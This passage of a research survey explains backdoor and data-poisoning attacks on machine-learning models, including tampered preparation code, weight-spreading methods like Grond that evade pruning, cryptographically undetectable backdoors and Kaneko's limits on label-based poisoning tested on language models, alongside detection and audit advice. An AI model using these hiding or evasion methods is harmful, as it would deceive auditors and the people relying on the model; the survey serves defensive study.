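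Suppose a company's past training runs took 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. Code that scored every batch on the training processor would add 3 hours and 20 minutes, far outside normal variation. Code that scored the data once and kept a list would add about 2 minutes, which the company would almost certainly miss if it looked only at the total. Stamping a fixed patch would add no measurable time. Comparing running times with a stable baseline can therefore reveal attacks that do a lot of computation during the run, but not the simplest ones.

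Some attacks also provide a baseline. If tampered code becomes active two thirds of the way through a run, the earlier steps show how long a step should take on that hardware and batch size. If it attacks one batch in ten, a plot of step times may show two clusters. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test this. Runs without tampering also have slow steps, for example when the program saves a copy of the model, but an unexplained jump in step time is a good reason to find out which operations are taking the time.

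A baseline can mislead if it comes from a system already tampered with, because every later run will match it. Ordinary updates can cause false alarms, since a clean new version may be faster or slower than the last. It helps to run the old and new versions on the same batches and machine and to ask for an explanation of any increase, though this still assumes that the old version was clean.

Generating examples makes more sense than storing them when the trigger can appear in many different ways. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that find and label the objects in a picture, using an ordinary mug as the trigger. A camera might see the mug from any angle or distance, so they photographed it from several sides and pasted it into the training pictures at different sizes and positions. In a preliminary test with a patch as the trigger, training with the patch in one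 position gave an average success rate of 5.9% when they moved the patch around the picture. Training with two positions raised this to between 17% and 47%.

Liu and colleagues resized the training set's pictures, about 118,000 in all, to 640 by 640 pixels and poisoned 30% of them for some attacks. Storing one altered version of each of those 35,400 pictures would take about 43.5 GB uncompressed, and storing a different version for each of the 20 epochs would take 870 GB. Code that generates the pictures needs only the photographs of the mug and a little processing time for each picture.

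In *DETOUR*, however, the attacker trains the model and then publishes it, so the processing happens offline, where the victim's monitors can't detect it. Someone who hid the same method in another company's preparation code would increase that company's running time. They would also risk discovery by anyone who looked at the batches, because nearly a third of the pictures would contain the same mug.

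Two studies from 2026 look at other code that developers take from outside. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious code supplied with a model added 13.8% to training time and 134 MB (0.55%) to graphics memory use, although the attacker contributed no training data. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious runtime library, with overhead described as negligible, made a backdoor succeed more than 97% of the time with a single poisoned example. A very low poison count should therefore give little reassurance to a developer who runs unreviewed code. The company with the 10-hour runs would easily notice an extra 13.8% (about 83 minutes), but it might well overlook the extra memory.

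### Theorems about attackers with limited time, information or memory

In theoretical computer science, a time-space tradeoff is often a theorem that any program solving a certain problem with a given amount of memory must take at least a certain amount of time. As of October 2026, there appears to be no such theorem for trigger backdoors planted by preparation code. Existing theorems cover what poisoning attackers can do in a feasible amount of time and how much seeing the data helps them. Work on streaming, a different problem, covers adversaries with little memory.

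Earlier work had shown that changing about √m of m training examples could be enough to cause a chosen failure, but only for an attacker with unlimited computation. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that an attacker can find suitable changes in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Defenders therefore have less reason to hope that such attacks take too long to find.

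Their theorem concerns a failure that is quick to check, such as misclassifying one particular picture, and that already occurs in some constant fraction of honest training runs. The attacker makes the failure almost certain by replacing about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 examples, √m is about 224, or 0.45% of the data. For a million, it is 1,000, or 0.1%. These figures indicate scale only, because the theorem gives the growth rate without the constant factors.

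Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it usually falls within 100 of 5,000. Someone who wants more heads than tails succeeds about half the time by luck. If they can turn over the first 100 tails, they fail only when the tosses give 4,900 heads or fewer, which happens about 2% of the time. Changing 1% of the coins therefore raises their chance of success from about 50% to about 98%. Training examples are harder to manipulate than coins because it isn't obvious which ones push the model towards the failure.

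The attack is online, meaning that the attacker decides what to do with each example after seeing only the examples so far. Preparation code is in the same position on its first pass through a dataset. But the attacker in the proof also runs the learning algorithm to see what it produces. With a modern neural network, each trial is a complete training run, and even one would roughly double the work. A polynomial-time attack can therefore still be impossible to hide from someone who monitors processor use.

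The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker can plant a trigger backdoor. Its proof only shows that an attacker can make a failure more frequent if it already happens reasonably often under honest training. A backdoor has to make the model give the attacker's answer on nearly all triggered inputs, and honest training almost never produces such a model.

Preparation code may also have an advantage because it can read the victim's data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares two attackers who know the learning algorithm and the distribution that the data come from. The data-aware attacker sees the training set before making the poisoned examples, while the data-oblivious attacker has to make them without seeing it. Both may add the same number of examples, with the same limit on their size.

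The main result is about feature selection, the task of finding which measurements matter. Deng and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants an irrelevant patient feature to appear to affect disease severity. The learner uses LASSO, which fits a linear model and gives many features a weight of exactly zero. The attacker wins if the poisoned examples change which features have non-zero weights. For certain data drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, Deng and colleagues prove that data-aware attackers are stronger than even the best data-oblivious attacker. In their experiments, attacks improved gradually as the attacker saw more of the data, but on some datasets an attacker who knew 20% of the data did hardly any better than one who knew none.

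An attacker who prepares 1,200 images without seeing the victim's dataset is data-oblivious. Code that examines each batch and decides what to alter is data-aware, at least for the data it has read so far. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the code reads the data even though the person who wrote it never sees it. Keeping a dataset secret might therefore weaken an attack that relies on stored examples, but it does nothing against code that the developer runs on that dataset.

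The same gap may not exist for backdoors. Peinemann and colleagues' one-example attack provably works for an attacker who has never seen the training data, although the poisoned example may need to be extremely large. Deng and colleagues' theorem covers attackers who must keep their examples small and who want to change which features are selected, not make a model respond to a trigger.

The clearest results on an adversary's memory come from the study of streaming algorithms. A streaming algorithm reads a long series of updates and keeps a running estimate, such as the number of different items present, without storing the whole series. The adversary sees each estimate and chooses the next update to try to make the algorithm go wrong. Most work lets the adversary remember everything. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, 2025) limits the adversary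 to the latest estimate and k bits of memory that last from one update to the next. The adversary can use unlimited working memory while choosing an update, but loses its contents afterwards.

An algorithm can provably remain accurate against an adversary with k bits of memory for a wide range of problems in which the order of the updates doesn't affect the correct answer. The proven upper bound on the memory the algorithm needs is multiplied by 2^k, so it doubles with each bit the adversary has, because k bits can be in only 2^k different states. If the algorithm also rounds its estimates to a small set of values, the adversary can do little more than switch between a limited number of prepared series of updates.

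That guarantee weakens quickly as the adversary's memory grows. For one standard estimation problem, the best known method against an adversary with unlimited memory needs memory that grows roughly as m^0.4, where m is now the number of updates. For a billion updates this is about 4,000, ignoring smaller factors. An adversary with only 12 bits of memory already gives 2^12 = 4,096. The list of 1,200 chosen examples in the illustration above takes 38,400 bits, so the bound would be useless against an adversary that stored even that short list.

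The setting that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues study suggests erasing the preparation program's working memory after every batch as a precaution, although they prove nothing about model training or triggers. Erasing it would stop tampered code from keeping a record of which examples it had chosen, unless the code could store the list elsewhere. It wouldn't stop code that stamps a fixed patch on random pictures, because that code needs no information from earlier batches.

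The closest theorem about triggers, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits the number of examples and requires polynomial time, but puts no limit on memory. It applies to a trigger rule that affects the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender has the model, knows the training procedure, and has as many representative examples as the attacker used, each correctly marked as triggered or not. Kaneko proves that if the attacker's training succeeds in polynomial time, the defender can repeat it and recover a close approximation of the rule. This would cover preparation code that only adds examples labelled according to the rule, but not code that blends or selects clean pictures to match a hidden gradient, because the rule then affects more than the labels.

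*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* concerns a model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is even further from data preparation, because its tampered training algorithm leaves the data unchanged and alters only how it generates the random numbers for the network's first layer.

A lower bound on the time or memory that preparation code needs to plant a backdoor would be more useful to a defender if it covered only backdoors that meet stricter conditions, such as correct labels and no trigger in the prepared data. A bound that covered every backdoor would be too low to help much, because a fixed patch needs only a few hundred bytes and a copying step. Until someone proves a bound for the stricter case, normal running time and memory use are not evidence that the prepared data are clean.

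## Measuring the traces a backdoor leaves in data, features and weights

A backdoor leaves traces even when the tampered code that plants it uses no noticeable time or memory. The trigger alters an input, the model responds differently to that input, and the model's weights encode this response. Someone who has both the trigger and the model can measure these changes to test a claim that an attack is stealthy.

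No set of tests can prove that a backdoor would escape every inspection. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues therefore measured footprints, which are differences between clean and backdoored behaviour in the input, the model's internal features and its weights. Their October 2026 study covers only image classifiers.

### A measurement for each place

A simple measure of the change to the input is the mean squared error between a picture and its copy with the trigger added. This is the average of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a picture of 100 pixels, a patch that changes four pixels by 0.5 gives 4 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.01. A faint haze that changes all 100 pixels by 0.1 also gives 0.01, although a person would notice the patch much sooner.

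Which attack looks stealthier can depend on the metric. On CIFAR-10, the *BadNets* patch has a lower mean squared error (0.0026) than Blend (0.0080), an attack that faintly mixes another image into the whole picture. But the patch's largest change to any pixel is 0.81, compared with 0.19 for Blend.

Internal features are the numbers that a network computes from a picture just before it chooses a class. ResNet18, the network in most of these tests, computes 512 of them. The silhouette score measures how far poisoned pictures form a separate group from clean ones. For each picture, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group, and b its average distance from the pictures in the other group. Then:

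silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The silhouette score measures how well clean and poisoned pictures separate in a model's features. For each picture, a is the average distance to the other pictures in its own group and b is the average distance to pictures in the other group. The score is b minus a, divided by the larger of the two, so if a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. The average over all pictures is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, *BadNets* scored 0.36 and Adap-Patch, an attack designed to avoid this separation, scored 0.05. Tajalli and colleagues calculated these scores after reducing the features to two dimensions, which distorts distances, so the scores are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute values.

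Trigger-activated change is a common measure for the weights. Each channel in a convolutional network such as ResNet18 responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the picture. The evaluator runs the same pictures through the model with and without the trigger and records how much each channel's output changes on average. If a channel gives (1, 2) for a clean picture and (4, 6) for its triggered copy, the change is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A channel that changes far more than the rest probably carries the backdoor, and a defender who found it could switch it off.

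Most of these measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned examples, so they are more useful to a researcher testing a known attack than to a customer who suspects a model has a backdoor. The exception is a metric calculated from the weights alone, which gives an upper limit on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. It is also the least stable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks from different random starting points, the order in which this metric ranked them changed almost every time.

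### Ten attacks under the same measurements

Tajalli and colleagues used ten published attacks to build backdoored ResNet18 models on four datasets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette). They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a finished model and needs no poisoned data. They measured the resulting 76 models with 16 metrics. They also ran some tests on VGG16 (another convolutional network) and ViT-Small (a transformer).

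The table gives their rating for each family of attacks, then each attack's average percentile in the order named. A lower percentile means a smaller footprint.

| Family | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend (*BadNets*, Blend) | Low to mixed (37, 62) | High (70, 59) | High (69, 45) |
| Imperceptible trigger (WaNet, BppAttack) | Low (31, 15) | Mixed (56, 67) | Mixed to high (69, 70) |
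| Adaptive (Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend) | Mixed (57, 69) | Low (23, 34) | Mixed (52, 40) |
| Clean-label (Narcissus, Grond) | High (89, 42) | Low to mixed (37, 33) | Low (38, 19) |
| Supply chain (DFST, DFBA) | Mixed (86, 27) | High (87, 100) | Mixed to high (52, 91) |

The percentiles are a better guide than the ratings, which are rough. Grond's family, for example, is rated "high" for input footprint, but mostly because of Narcissus.

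An attack that leaves a small trace in one place often leaves a large one in another, and no attack leaves the smallest trace in more than one place. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of shades in a picture, leaves the smallest trace in the input but one of the largest in the weights. Narcissus leaves fairly small traces inside the model, but its trigger changes the picture more than any other.

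Five of the ten attacks require only the ability to contribute data: *BadNets*, Blend, Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and Narcissus. Each scores at the 57th percentile or higher in at least one of data, features and weights. Adap-Patch's worst score is the lowest of the five, but it reached a 60% attack success rate in only two of its eight tests.

Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether different metrics ranked the attacks in the same order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Input metrics ranked the attacks fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.66. The average was −0.11 between input and feature metrics, and −0.24 between input and weight metrics.

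The negative correlations suggest that hiding the trigger makes the trace in the weights larger, but the evidence is weak. Results from the same attack are not independent, so the researchers recalculated the correlations by resampling whole attacks. The 95% interval for the correlation between input and weights then ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. They have much better evidence that a measurement in one place can't replace one in another. Average agreement was 0.50 higher within a place than across places (interval 0.28 to 0.62).

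Grond is an exception to the pattern. It is the most balanced attack, with no average above the 42nd percentile. Two of the study's four authors, Xu and Picek, also helped create Grond, but they have published the models and most of the data, so others can check the result.

An attack can also look quiet because it failed. The smallest feature footprint in the study belongs to an Adap-Patch model on Tiny-ImageNet with an attack success rate of only 41.6%. A model that hasn't learned the trigger should process triggered pictures much like any others. The researchers repeated their rankings without the models below 60% success, and this did not change which attacks were quietest in the data, features or weights.

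Keeping the traces in the input small barely reduces an attack's success. BppAttack and DFBA left the smallest traces there and still had success rates close to 100%. In the features and weights, however, the attacks with the smallest traces succeeded less often.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of model. The feature rankings on VGG16 were similar to those on ResNet18, but those on ViT-Small were quite different, partly because several attacks hardly worked on it. The weight metrics rely on convolutional channels, so the researchers could not apply them to ViT-Small, which is a transformer. Language models are also transformers, so this study provides little evidence about their weights.

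### Spreading the trace through the weights

An attacker who expects someone to examine the weights can also try to reduce the traces a backdoor leaves there. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested how much existing attacks needed this by running 12 of them against 17 defences. Nine of the defences try to repair the model, four by pruning (switching off suspicious channels) and five by fine-tuning it to overwrite the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, each attack's success rate fell below 60% against at least one of these nine defences.

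After pruning, attacks with invisible triggers succeeded less often than the older visible ones. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, had an average success rate of 2.6%, compared with 34% for BadNets and 40% for Blend. Xu and colleagues suggest that a tiny change in the picture only works if it causes a strong reaction inside the model, which would make the backdoor easier to prune. This conjecture fits the large internal footprints that Tajalli and colleagues later measured for the same kind of attack.

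Grond, Xu and colleagues' own attack, adds a step to training that repeatedly weakens the channels that stand out most, which spreads the backdoor across many channels. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98% of the time before any repair, 92% on average after pruning and 93% after fine-tuning. The attack needs this step to survive repair. In a test on another network, one fine-tuning repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.4% when the step was left out, but left it at 92% when the step was included.

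The researchers then tested a defender who, unrealistically, knows the trigger and can switch off the channels that react to it most. Against ten of the other attacks, this could remove the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. Against Grond, removing the backdoor also lowered clean accuracy, because the model used the same channels for clean inputs.

The attacker needs control of training to add this extra step. Someone who only contributes pictures can't do it, and a developer who reviews their own training code might find it. The attack was also less reliable in the 2026 measurements. At the higher poisoning rates, its success ranged from 59% to 93% across the four datasets, and at a rate of 0.3% it failed almost completely on Imagenette.

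### More poison lasts longer but shows more

Attackers who can only contribute data can choose how many poisoned examples to supply, but not how the model stores the backdoor. In *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that these attackers must compromise, because a defender can easily repair the model if there are too few poisoned examples and easily tell that it has a backdoor if there are too many. (Muhamed and colleagues' 2026 paper has a similar title but is unrelated.)

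One detector makes a repaired copy of a model and searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. To test it, researchers trained clean and backdoored models and gave each a suspicion score. They calculated the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the results for *BadNets*.

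| Training set | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The compromise matters most while the attack is still gaining strength. Once the trigger works on nearly every picture, adding more poison makes little difference to detection. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 50 poisoned pictures, the score was 0.76.

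Repair lowers a model's clean accuracy more when more of its training images were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point for a model trained with 10 poisoned images and by nearly two for a model trained with 2,000.

To repair the model, the defender fine-tunes a copy on a small set of trusted pictures, keeping the weights close to the originals while pushing the internal features away from their old arrangement. Training on the trusted pictures keeps the model classifying clean pictures correctly, but nothing preserves its response to triggered ones.

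Lukas and Kerschbaum tested this on six data-poisoning attacks, stopping whenever clean accuracy had fallen by two percentage points. They counted a model as repaired if attack success was 5% or less. On CIFAR-10, 500 trusted images, or 1% of the training set, were enough to repair the models for all six attacks. On ImageNet, 1% left attack success as high as 48%, but 2.5%, or roughly 31,000 images, was enough. These figures are tentative because each comes from a single run and the ImageNet attackers fine-tuned a clean model instead of training a poisoned one from scratch.

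Backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models but easier to detect in them. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, a full repair often reduced accuracy far more, by up to eight percentage points, but the detector still reliably identified the backdoored versions. A developer might do better to discard such a model than to repair it.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks to defeat their own repair. One works through data alone and teaches the model several separate triggers, which the attacker later uses together. It kept at least 35% of its success after repair but was easy to detect. The other requires control of training and stores the backdoor in a small part of the weights. It kept at least 75% success, with a detection score of at most 0.66.

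Grond is further evidence that an attacker who controls training can escape the compromise, in this case by spreading the backdoor out instead of concentrating it. But the 17 defences Xu and colleagues tested did not include Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair, so nobody has shown that Grond would survive it. Among attacks that only involve contributing data, Narcissus came closest in Xu and colleagues' tests. It kept an average success rate of 64% after fine-tuning, though the most effective repair cut that to 24%.

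A perfectly hidden backdoor may not last. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that enough fine-tuning removes even backdoors based on formal undetectability, because that much fine-tuning amounts to retraining the model.

### How to read a claim of stealth

1. Identify which observer the claim is about, and check which pictures the researchers measured. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus trigger has a mean squared error about eight times larger in the pictures that activate the backdoor than in the training data. Someone who inspects only the training data never sees the stronger version.

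2. Look at the metric alongside the attack success rate. A claim of general stealth needs at least one measurement from each place, on models where the attack works. An average can hide a strong trace, as with DFBA, which puts its backdoor in a single channel per layer. Its largest trigger-activated change on CIFAR-10 was 413, compared with 3.9 for *BadNets* at 5% poisoning, but DFBA scored lower than *BadNets* on a metric that averages over channels.

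3. Find the false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues report that five detectors each caught at most 5 of 20 Grond models, but the same results include no clean models. A detector that also flagged a quarter of clean models would be no better than guessing. They do give both figures for a filter that searches the training data. With 2.5% poisoning, it caught 9% of Grond's poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones, so a random selection would have done better. At 5% poisoning, the same filter caught all but one of 2,500. The clean models in a comparison also have to be a fair match, which is why *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds random noise to the weights of its clean models.

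4. Check whether the defender could adapt. An attack that beats a fixed list of published defences may fail against someone who knows how it works, so look for a test like the one in which Xu and colleagues gave the defender the trigger. For a claim about a defence, ask the same about the attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than their creators had reported.

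## What an auditor with limited computation can and cannot find

Some researchers have tried to prove that no feasible test, existing or future, could find a certain backdoor, rather than trying an attack against published defences. Others have proved that some backdoors can't be hidden this well. Which result applies depends mostly on how the backdoor got into the model.

### Two distributions that no feasible test can tell apart

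Training involves random choices, so the same program produces a slightly different model each time. Honest training therefore produces one distribution of possible models, and an attacker who plants a backdoor produces another. An auditor receives a single model and has to decide which distribution it came from.

A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. If it flags 30% of backdoored models and 25% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.05. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and tossing a coin has an advantage of 0.

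Cryptographers call the two distributions statistically indistinguishable if they are almost identical. No test can then have a large advantage in telling them apart, however much computation it uses. Computational indistinguishability is weaker. It allows the distributions to be very different, as long as no polynomial-time test has more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose a program stretches a secret key of 128 random bits into a string of a million bits. It can produce at most 2^128 strings, a tiny fraction of all the strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could check whether the program can produce a given string by trying every key. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about ten trillion years. If the program is well designed, nobody knows a much faster test.

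Nobody has proved that such programs exist, either. A proof of undetectability shows that anyone who could find the backdoor efficiently could also solve another problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. If that problem does have an efficient solution, the proof no longer guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable.

### Hiding a backdoor in a model's structure or its random numbers

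Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, applied this idea to customers who pay a company to train a classifier. In their example, a bank outsources its loan model to a dishonest trainer, who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can make small changes to any application so that the model approves it.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier answers as usual. If the check passes, the added part of the model changes the answer.

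An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This holds for any kind of classifier, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor make new ones, because each needs its own signature. But an auditor who examines a loan model's network might well find the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide.

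An attacker can provably rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning, although a developer would probably become suspicious when fine-tuning had no effect.

Their second construction remains undetectable even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to a simple model that uses random Fourier features. The training program first draws random weights for each feature from a Gaussian distribution. To compute a feature, the model multiplies the input numbers by these weights, adds the products and a random offset, and takes the cosine of 2π times the total. The program then learns how much each feature should count, and the model's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the features.

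The attacker changes only how the program draws the random weights, using a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every feature's total by a whole number plus very nearly a half. For example, a feature whose total moves from 0.1 to 0.6 changes from the cosine of 36 degrees, about 0.81, to the cosine of 216 degrees, about −0.81. When every feature changes sign, so does the weighted sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

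Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no feasible test can tell these weights from honestly generated ones unless certain lattice problems are easier than cryptographers believe. These problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their being hard. They describe a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

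This result matters to an auditor of a data pipeline because the attack works with clean data and the agreed training program. A customer could demand proof of both and still receive a backdoored model if the trainer chose the random numbers, so someone other than the trainer has to control the seeds. A weakness of the attack is that anyone who obtains an input and its triggered copy can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any other input.

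*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* later extended these guarantees to more realistic networks, namely deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even an auditor with unlimited computation has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression this bound is about 0.1, so the guarantee is fairly loose unless the compression is extreme.

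Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the backdoor's owner can feasibly find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The paper also points out that the key in the 2022 attack on Fourier features gives its owner no special power, because people without it can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the attacker's own.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers backdoors in downloadable pretrained image classifiers. The backdoor attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the tests. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can detect slight extra variation along a hidden direction involving only a few of many coordinates. It compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has similar random noise in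 its weights. A customer with the original weights could therefore see that they had changed, but could not feasibly tell whether the change included a backdoor.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 attack with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. They didn't try to reproduce the lattice argument, so the claim that no feasible test can detect the backdoor still depends on the original proof.

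### Teaching a trigger rule through labels

None of these undetectable backdoors comes from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would be a poor way to plant one, because statistical methods had already found traces of poisoning. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko proves a limit on what poisoning can achieve.

Blocking one trigger helps a defender little if the attacker can easily produce another, so recovering the trigger rule itself would be better. Kaneko proves that if the rule affects training only through the labels, an attacker cannot use poisoned data to install one that nobody else can feasibly reconstruct.

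The proof uses these definitions:

- V is the trigger rule (1 for a trigger, 0 otherwise).
- S is the attacker's sample of inputs, each labelled with V's answer. For a language model, the label takes the form of a response, which is the attacker's chosen output for triggers and a normal answer otherwise.
- Train is the procedure that turns S into a model. Its settings, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V.
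- B is a check on the model's response to an input. It returns 1 if the backdoor fired.
- ε₁ is the share of triggers that the model misses, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which the backdoor fires by mistake.

Both error rates have to be low, because a model that always gives the attacker's output never misses a trigger but hasn't learned the rule. The inputs in S must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the two rates. The attacker may choose that distribution, for instance to include plenty of triggers.

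The central lemma is that installing V in this way amounts to learning V. The proof is short:

1. Run Train on S to get a model.
2. For any new input x, run the model and apply the check. Call the result h(x), so that h(x) = B(Train(S), x).
3. Training and checking both take polynomial time, so computing h does too.
4. The only information about V that goes into h is the labels in S. An algorithm that takes labelled examples of a rule and returns an approximation of it is a learning algorithm.
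5. The approximation is wrong exactly when the model misses a trigger or fires by mistake, so:

error of h = ε₁ × (share of inputs that are triggers) + ε₀ × (share that are not)

If 2% of inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and fires on 1% of the rest, its error is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0118, or about 1.2%. A rule that never fired would have an error of only 2%. When triggers are rare, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore more informative than the overall error, and h has the same two rates as the backdoored model.

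Suppose a defender has as many labelled observations as the attacker used, from the same distribution. As is usual in cryptography, Kaneko assumes that everything except the secret rule is public, including the training procedure. The defender can therefore run that procedure on their own observations and get a rule that meets the same accuracy standard as the attacker's.

If V is feasible to learn, the defender can rebuild it with no more observations than the attacker needed. Otherwise, no feasible poisoning attack of this kind can install it, because a successful attack would itself be a feasible way to learn V.

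A secret key doesn't solve this problem for the attacker. If a model computes the rule without outside help, the key must be in its input or its weights. A defender with full access can read the input, including the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a deployed model). If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again.

The limit on what poisoned labels can install is probably the more useful half of the result, because it holds even if the defender has no observations. A defender can use a rebuilt rule to find which inputs would set off the backdoor, but someone who can recognise the attacker's output could also find them by running the suspect model.

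### Testing the result on language models

Kaneko tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each test, the attacker fine-tuned a model to answer every trigger with the same hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The tests go slightly beyond what the proof guarantees, because the defender trained for yes-or-no answers instead of repeating the attacker's procedure.

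In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the products and divides the sum by 1,024. The sequence is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

In a smaller version, the sequence has three numbers and the weighted sum is divided by 8, so a remainder of 4 or more means the sequence is a trigger. With the weights 3, 5 and 2, the sequence 1, 2, 6 gives 3 + 10 + 12 = 25. The remainder is 1, so this sequence isn't a trigger. Changing the first number to 2 raises the sum to 28, which leaves a remainder of 4 and makes the new sequence a trigger.

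In the simple version of the experiment, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one secret position mattered. In the complex version, all 16 weights were random. About half of all sequences were triggers in both versions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the four models' range of accuracy on new sequences.

| Triggers in the poisoned data | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Complex rule: attacker | Complex rule: defender |
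|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the complex one was hard to learn, and the attacker couldn't install it. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models were 82 to 87% accurate on the complex rule's training examples, so they had memorised many answers without learning the rule.

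Recovering the random weights is a standard hard problem in cryptography when the sequences are long enough, but sequences of 16 numbers are too short to make it hard. Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient-based training to learn rules like this one. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the rule, but it doesn't test whether a specialised code-breaking method could.

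The second experiment used a more familiar type of trigger, a set of one to ten strings that must all appear in the text. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in roughly threefold steps, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For each number of strings, the defender's median size was either equal to the attacker's or one step larger. A one-step difference could still mean that the defender needed three times as many examples.

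In that comparison, the defender's labels came from the attacker's specification of the rule. Kaneko also tried a defender who had only the backdoored model and used a published tool, PICCOLO, to guess which strings might trigger the backdoor. This defender labelled each input by whether the model gave the attacker's output. The method worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings and took about one step more for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. PICCOLO also required the attacker's intended output, which a real defender might not know.

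The third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, depending on the attack, and the defender's was between 80% and 88%. These triggers may avoid particular detectors, but they are not hard to learn from labelled examples.

### Why the point of entry matters

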